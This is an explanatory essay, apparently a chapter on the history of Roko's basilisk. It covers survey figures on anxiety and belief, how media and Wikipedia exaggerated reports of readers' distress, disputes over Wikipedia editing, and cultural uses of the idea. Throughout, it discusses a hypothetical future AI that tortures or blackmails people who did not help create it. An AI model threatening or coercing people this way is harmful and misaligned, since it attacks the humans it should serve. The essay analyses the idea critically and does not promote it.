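Neither Auerbach nor Yudkowsky gave a number. Gwern, quoted on LessWrong's page, thought "only a few" members took the basilisk very seriously. Another member guessed that perhaps fewer than ten people believed in it, and that a larger group avoided the subject just in case, because of how Yudkowsky had reacted. The editor who started RationalWiki's article said the emails from worried readers stopped after it was published.

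The best figures come from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which went to readers of LessWrong and of the blogs and forums that many of its members had moved to. About half of the 3,083 respondents answered a question on whether they had ever felt "any sort of anxiety" about the basilisk. According to RationalWiki, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but only because they worried about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

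So about one in five had felt some anxiety, but a moment's unease was enough to count. The survey also asked for the longest time people had spent worrying about the basilisk:

| Longest time spent worrying | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 714 |
| Up to an hour | 711 |
| A day to a week | 80 |
| A month or more | 13 |

On this question, 804 people reported some worry, although only 331 had reported any anxiety. Many respondents evidently didn't count a few seconds or minutes of worrying as anxiety, so the figure of one in five depends a lot on the wording. The worry was serious for a small number of people, though, and four said it had lasted for years.

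The survey asked about belief in Roko's argument separately from anxiety about it. 75 people (5.1%) said the argument was correct, 339 (23.1%) said it was correct but that its conclusions didn't apply for other reasons, and 1,055 (71.8%) said it was wrong. The survey's organiser was surprised that even 5% said yes, but pointed out that a few per cent of people will agree to almost anything in a survey. Eight of the 75 had already said they didn't know what the basilisk was.

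More people, 199, thought that ideas like the basilisk could be dangerous for reasons to do with decision theory. Most of them can't have been among the 75 who simply called Roko's argument correct. They were closer to Yudkowsky's position, that the basilisk doesn't work but something like it might. Auerbach was right that people could fear the idea without expecting the basilisk to exist, but even this fear was a minority view. 809 people (53.4%) saw no danger at all, including the danger of looking foolish.

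The organiser also checked Slate's line about autism. Autistic respondents were somewhat more likely than others to have felt anxious about the basilisk, but anxiety disorders, especially obsessive-compulsive disorder, made a much bigger difference.

The survey can't show how many people Roko's post frightened in 2010, because its self-selected respondents answered after years of publicity. Only 239 (13.4%) of those who answered a question about the blogs they read were regular LessWrong readers. People like Roko, who had left the site and tried to put these ideas behind them, were unlikely to see the survey.

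## How later coverage repeated and changed the story

Auerbach wrote in Slate that Roko had brought several LessWrong users "to the point of breakdown". The claim began with one person's nightmares, and by 2021 Wikipedia's article on LessWrong was reporting nervous breakdowns. The other versions of the claim appear in Roko's post, Yudkowsky's deletion notice and a 2012 article by Nitasha Tiku for the New York Observer.

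| Version | Who suffered | What they suffered | Who reportedly said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roko's post, July 2010 | One person at SIAI | Terrible nightmares | Roko |
| Deletion notice, July 2010 | At least some readers | Psychological damage | Yudkowsky |
| Observer, July 2012 | A reader | A nervous breakdown | Rumour |
| Slate, July 2014 | Several LessWrong users | Nightmares, near-breakdown | Yudkowsky |
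| Wikipedia, 2021 | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns | Yudkowsky |

### From nightmares to nervous breakdowns

Roko mentioned the nightmares, without naming the person who had them, to show that somebody could take the threat of punishment seriously enough to act on it. In 2021 another LessWrong member contacted the person, who described periods of anxiety while a visiting fellow at SIAI in 2009–10 and earlier. The anxiety was about timeless decision theory (TDT), acausal blackmail and the possibility of living in a simulation, rather than the basilisk in particular. The person said that none of it amounted to a nervous breakdown and that an observer would not have noticed much unusual. This is the only first-hand account, though the person may have played down the anxiety.

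In his deletion notice, Yudkowsky made a stronger claim than Roko had, saying that the post itself had harmed more than one person. He did not say who they were or how he knew. A member who had read the post wrote soon afterwards that it contained evidence of this kind of harm, probably meaning the nightmares. If Yudkowsky was relying on the same remark, he had already turned one case into several, but he may also have heard from readers privately.

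Tiku's article came out on 25 July 2012 on Betabeat, the Observer's technology site. She wrote that LessWrong was rumoured to have removed the discussion "after a reader had a nervous breakdown". This is the earliest surviving version to mention a breakdown, and it is unknown where she heard it.

Auerbach dropped that warning and attributed the claim to Yudkowsky. He also wrote that Roko had "already given nightmares" to several people. The nightmares mentioned in Roko's post happened before he published it, so it can't have caused them. Auerbach may have been paraphrasing the deletion notice, which RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces in full. He could have turned "psychological damage to at least some readers" into several people near breakdown without acting in bad faith. He may also have read Tiku's article, or seen a comment that has since disappeared. One LessWrong member who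 remembered the 2010 argument thought it quite likely that someone had said something of the sort.

Wikipedia's editors then wrote that Yudkowsky banned the topic because he "had stated that it caused some readers to have nervous breakdowns". They seem to have combined two sources. Slate had named Yudkowsky but had not said that anyone actually had a breakdown, while the Observer had reported only a rumour that one reader did. Neither had reported that Yudkowsky said several people had broken down.

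### The argument over Wikipedia's sentence

In 2021 someone new to the story found the sentence bizarre and asked LessWrong members whether it was true. Rob Bensinger, a former Wikipedia administrator, answered that none of its three cited sources supported it. He thought it had come from the Observer's rumour, which he believed was a garbled version of Roko's remark about nightmares.

Bensinger was right that the sentence was badly sourced, but his explanation left out that one of its citations, Slate's article, comes close to the disputed claim and attributes it to Yudkowsky. Another member found this by checking the citations. Bensinger also didn't mention the deletion notice, in which Yudkowsky had said that the post harmed readers. The sentence would have been accurate if it had said that Yudkowsky "reported psychological damage to some readers."

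The newcomer defended keeping the sentence, arguing that nobody had produced evidence against it that met Wikipedia's standards. The newcomer said the only direct refutation would be a statement from Yudkowsky that readers' emotional reactions had played no part in the ban. Bensinger correctly replied that an editor who wants to include a claim has to support it. Yudkowsky also couldn't truthfully have made the statement the newcomer wanted, because his notice gave psychological damage as a sufficient reason for the deletion.

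The newcomer also argued, more convincingly, that even if "nervous breakdowns" was an exaggeration, censoring a thought experiment partly to protect readers' feelings reflected badly on a forum devoted to clear thinking. But the newcomer later read new posts about several organisations close to LessWrong and decided that the sentence was accurate enough. Other members had agreed that mental health problems were probably more common than average in the community, but pointed out that it might attract people who already had them. None of this shows that the basilisk caused anyone's breakdown.

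Slate's version is still circulating. West Coast Stat Views' July 2026 blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* quotes a long passage by the commentator Carl Brown, who repeats Auerbach's sentence about nightmares and breakdown word for word and credits Slate. This is the only step in the story's spread where the copying is certain. Brown says that some people who worry about AI say they don't believe any version of the basilisk. The blogger is less careful and goes on to discuss what "terrorized all these True Believers".

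### Wikipedia's rules and Gerard's editing

Wikipedia asks its editors to rely on published sources with a reputation for checking facts and forbids original research. In practice, editors can usually cite newspapers and magazines but not forum posts. These rules work well for most subjects but worked badly for the basilisk, because the best evidence was in deleted forum comments and the press had reported the story loosely. One LessWrong member suggested asking the forum's administrators for Yudkowsky's deleted reply, but admitted that Wikipedia couldn't cite it.

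David Gerard, the RationalWiki editor, had been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 and knew this problem well. *Reliable Sources*, a hostile 2024 essay by tracingwoodgrains, gives the fullest account of his work on Wikipedia and portrays him as obsessed with the basilisk. In his early days on LessWrong, Gerard wrote that anyone who had been quoted in a newspaper would laugh at calling newspapers reliable. He later strictly defended Wikipedia's rule on reliable sources, writing that if something wasn't in a reliable source "then the real world didn't care".

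Gerard was not eager for LessWrong to have a Wikipedia article, and in March 2014 he warned members who wanted one that it was "a curse". It was another administrator, Sandstein, who introduced the basilisk into the article, adding a section on it the day after Slate's piece appeared. Gerard started with minor changes to that section a day later. According to tracingwoodgrains, he later became the article's most frequent editor and added more of its substance than anyone else.

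In 2015 he removed a large block of favourable text, saying that an encyclopedia article "should not read like publicity material". After other editors merged the basilisk section into the site's history, he separated it again. In 2018 he deleted news of the forum's redesign because no reliable source had covered it. He defended his emphasis on neoreaction, a far-right movement opposed to democracy, by saying it was one of two things LessWrong was famous for in the wider world, the other presumably being the basilisk.

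Each of these edits is defensible under Wikipedia's rules, and Gerard had a point about the basilisk's fame. An encyclopedia should give a lot of space to what outsiders have written about, and they had written a lot about the basilisk. But press attention is a poor guide to what a forum is like, especially when one deleted post makes a better story than thousands of ordinary discussions. A reader commenting on the essay recalled checking Wikipedia before joining LessWrong and finding the article mostly right but oddly fixated on the basilisk. The reader also had a friend who thought everyone on the forum was an idiot "because basilisk thing".

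One of the essay's complaints is weak. It criticises Gerard for fighting to keep a statement implying that the taboo had lasted five years. The ban did last five years, although members sometimes managed to discuss the subject.

Gerard's own claims about belief in the basilisk were sometimes much worse than his edits. On a Wikipedia noticeboard for fringe theories, he wrote that effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible with money and time, kept rating "give all your money to avert Roko's basilisk" as an excellent charitable cause. This was a serious misrepresentation if he meant it literally, and a poor way to settle how an encyclopedia should describe people if he was joking. It also goes well beyond the claim in RationalWiki's article that some people take the argument seriously.

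### Did Gerard create his own sources?

In 2017 LessWrong members accused Gerard of something close to citogenesis. They said he wrote about the basilisk on RationalWiki, journalists picked it up, and he then cited the journalists on Wikipedia. One member thought most press mentions of the basilisk went back to RationalWiki's article, but admitted this would be the hardest part to prove. The same member suggested that nobody would have cared about the subject without Gerard's work.

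That last suggestion is hard to believe. Tiku had mentioned the affair in 2012, and writers would sooner or later have picked up the story of a deleted post about a torturing AI and the furious reply in capitals. RationalWiki's article had the more modest effect of making the story much easier to find and retell.

The essay's best evidence of circular sourcing concerns neoreaction. Gerard helped his friend Elizabeth Sandifer with the research, editing and publicity for her book *Neoreaction a Basilisk*, which cited his RationalWiki article on the basilisk. Another writer then published an essay about the book, and Gerard cited that essay on Wikipedia to support a link between LessWrong and neoreaction. This is a problem because a reader would take the cited essay for an independent source. But the circular sourcing doesn't show that he created the evidence for the basilisk, since the post,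 the ban and Yudkowsky's reply all existed before he joined LessWrong.

The essay also does not credit Gerard with the sentence about breakdowns. He apparently stopped working on the LessWrong article after Wikipedia's editors banned him from making edits about Scott Alexander, a blogger who had become popular on LessWrong and whom Gerard had criticised for years.

### How Wikipedia's account changed

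For a time the basilisk had no Wikipedia article of its own. In 2021 Wikipedia's editors decided to redirect the topic to the article on LessWrong, which had a short section that relied heavily on Auerbach. Bensinger complained that the section's one quotation about the affair was Auerbach's warning about people with "messianic ambitions" who think they have transcended conventional morality. The quotation gave newcomers an opinion about LessWrong without enough background to judge it.

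A separate article existed again by 2022. A 2024 copy of its introduction says that many LessWrong users dismissed the idea as speculation. It also says that Yudkowsky "reported users who panicked upon reading the theory", and that this led to the ban. "Panicked" is milder than "nervous breakdowns" and closer to the deletion notice, although the notice mentions neither.

By November 2026 the introduction no longer attributed the reports of panic to Yudkowsky. It said that he considered the basilisk a potential information hazard, meaning information that can harm people if it is known or spread, and that people later dismissed the reports of panic "as exaggerations or inconsequential". The body cited Bensinger's 2015 post, *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, to support the point that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. The article on LessWrong also no longer mentioned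 breakdowns, and said that Yudkowsky was concerned about distress to readers.

These changes made Wikipedia more accurate, but the editors had partly replaced one interested source with another. The November 2026 text cites LessWrong's wiki twelve times and Slate ten. To dismiss the panic, it cites that wiki, a Reddit comment by Yudkowsky and an article in Vice. LessWrong's side has good arguments that the reports were exaggerated, but it also has the strongest interest in that conclusion. "Inconsequential" is too strong a word for the distress of people who wrote to RationalWiki for help or told other members that they were traumatised.

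The editors also introduced a mistake by saying that Yudkowsky rejected the idea because a friendly AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed. That was the commenters' main objection in 2010, and Yudkowsky later said it wasn't decisive.

### Musk and Grimes

In May 2018 the basilisk became part of the story of how Elon Musk and the musician Grimes began their relationship. Grimes had included a character called Rococo Basilisk in the 2015 video for her song "Flesh Without Blood", and described her as doomed to eternal torture by an AI but also a bit like Marie Antoinette. Three years later Musk thought of the same pun on Roko and rococo, the ornate eighteenth-century style. He found that Grimes had already used it and contacted her. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke.

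Journalists now had a reason to explain the basilisk to people who had no interest in LessWrong. Vice and The Conversation published explainers with similar headlines. Neither Musk nor Grimes had said they believed the argument, and The Conversation's writer didn't claim they did. The writer treats the basilisk as a puzzle and a source of jokes, and ends by wondering whether the couple might be in trouble for making fun of AI.

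The Conversation's retelling is loose, though. In it, Roko asks what we should do if we are certain that an all-powerful AI is coming, when helping it would make us obsolete and refusing might bring eternal punishment. But the AI Roko described would have given most people a world of plenty. The writer also says that, to deter insurrection, the AI would torture people who "opposed or resisted" it, whereas Roko was worried about donors who supported the project but gave too little.

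The writer repeats Slate's selective quotation of Yudkowsky, leaving out his advice to ignore blackmail. The piece says Yudkowsky considered the basilisk an information hazard, which it defines as a risk from spreading "(true) information". A reader would reasonably conclude that Yudkowsky thought Roko was right.

Grimes continued the joke in the press release for her later song "We Appreciate Power", which said that future AI overlords would see that listeners had supported them and be "less likely to delete your offspring". A play called *Roko's Basilisk* ran at a Washington festival in 2018, and an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* referred to the idea in 2025. By then many people knew the basilisk from popular culture, and the fact that they knew about it was very little evidence of what they believed.

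### The basilisk as religion

Critics, including RationalWiki's editors, compared the basilisk to religion from early on. Beth Singler turned the comparison into an academic argument in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?*, published the same month as the stories about Musk and Grimes. She treats expectations of the singularity as an example of implicit religion, in which apparently secular commitments take a religious form. She finds this especially interesting in a community that looks down on religion and wants to perfect human reason.

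Singler says the post caused "uproar and anxiety" on the forum, which is a fair description if it isn't taken to mean that most members were anxious. Her argument doesn't depend on there being many believers, because people can borrow the structure of a religious argument, with a judge, a punishment and a way to be saved, while thinking the argument is bad.

She also used better sources than most journalists did. Her references include Yudkowsky's 2010 reply, his 2014 explanation on Reddit, LessWrong's wiki page and Slate's article. She had to use RationalWiki's copies of the original post and the 2010 reply, since the site was by then archiving the affair as well as criticizing it.

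The religious comparison reached a wider audience in August 2019, when the BBC published an article by Sumit Paul-Choudhury about the future of religion. Wikipedia cites the article in comparing the basilisk with Pascal's wager and in discussing implicit religion. The comparison can also turn into a claim that people really worship the AI. The blog West Coast Stat Views calls the basilisk the story of "a vengeful God casting you into hell, nothing more, nothing less", and accuses the people who fear it of believing in magic.

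### The basilisk as a danger

In 2025 the basilisk became part of a story about real violence when The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota had been preoccupied with it. LaSota, a former LessWrong commenter, was the central figure of the Zizians, a fringe group that journalists have linked to a series of killings. LessWrong and its associated meetups had banned the group for what they described as aggressive behaviour.

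The Times quoted a passage from LaSota's blog that described coming to believe that continuing to try to save the world would lead to torture by "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s". This first-hand account is much better evidence of fear than a rumour about an unnamed reader, but it concerns only one person. The punishment LaSota feared is also nearly the reverse of Roko's, in which a benevolent AI punishes people who did too little to help.

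The passage lends some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a variant of the argument might hurt people even if Roko's version failed. It doesn't show that the variant was sound, or that it led to any killing. Anna Salamon, who directs the Center for Applied Rationality, an organisation close to LessWrong, gave a broader explanation of the group's beliefs. She pointed to the idea that AI will either solve every problem or kill everyone, and said this was already "a chunk of the way" towards the dynamics of a doomsday cult. People can hold that idea without having heard of the basilisk.

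### Shorthand for the tech elite

By September 2026, the basilisk had appeared in criticism of the AI industry as a whole. In Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026), Albert Burneko calls it popular among "hyper-rationalists, futurists, effective altruists" and people in the technology industry, who he says control a critical share of the world economy. He doesn't say whether they believe the argument or only like talking about it, and offers no evidence for either. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community, only about 5% had simply called the argument correct.

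Burneko wrote his article in response to posts by two engineers at the AI company Anthropic, who said that AI might kill everyone within about a decade. He asks why people who believe this keep building AI, though he acknowledges that one of the two had resigned. He thinks they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to develop it. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, in which people are supposed to obey an imagined future instead of deciding what future they want, and he calls this way of thinking "fascist". The critic Ana Teixeira Pinto had made a related charge in the journal *Third Text* in 2019, connecting the basilisk with a new form of fascist ideology.

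Burneko asks a good question about the engineers, but the basilisk doesn't help him answer it. The engineers were afraid of extinction, which is a reason to stop building AI, while the basilisk threatens people who don't help to build it. Neither of the posts he quotes mentions punishment. In Burneko's version, the AI also punishes anyone who opposed it or refused to take part, and he concludes that the sensible response is to help create it. But Roko did not accept the future he described as inevitable, and wanted SIAI to change its plans so that the AI could never make such a threat.
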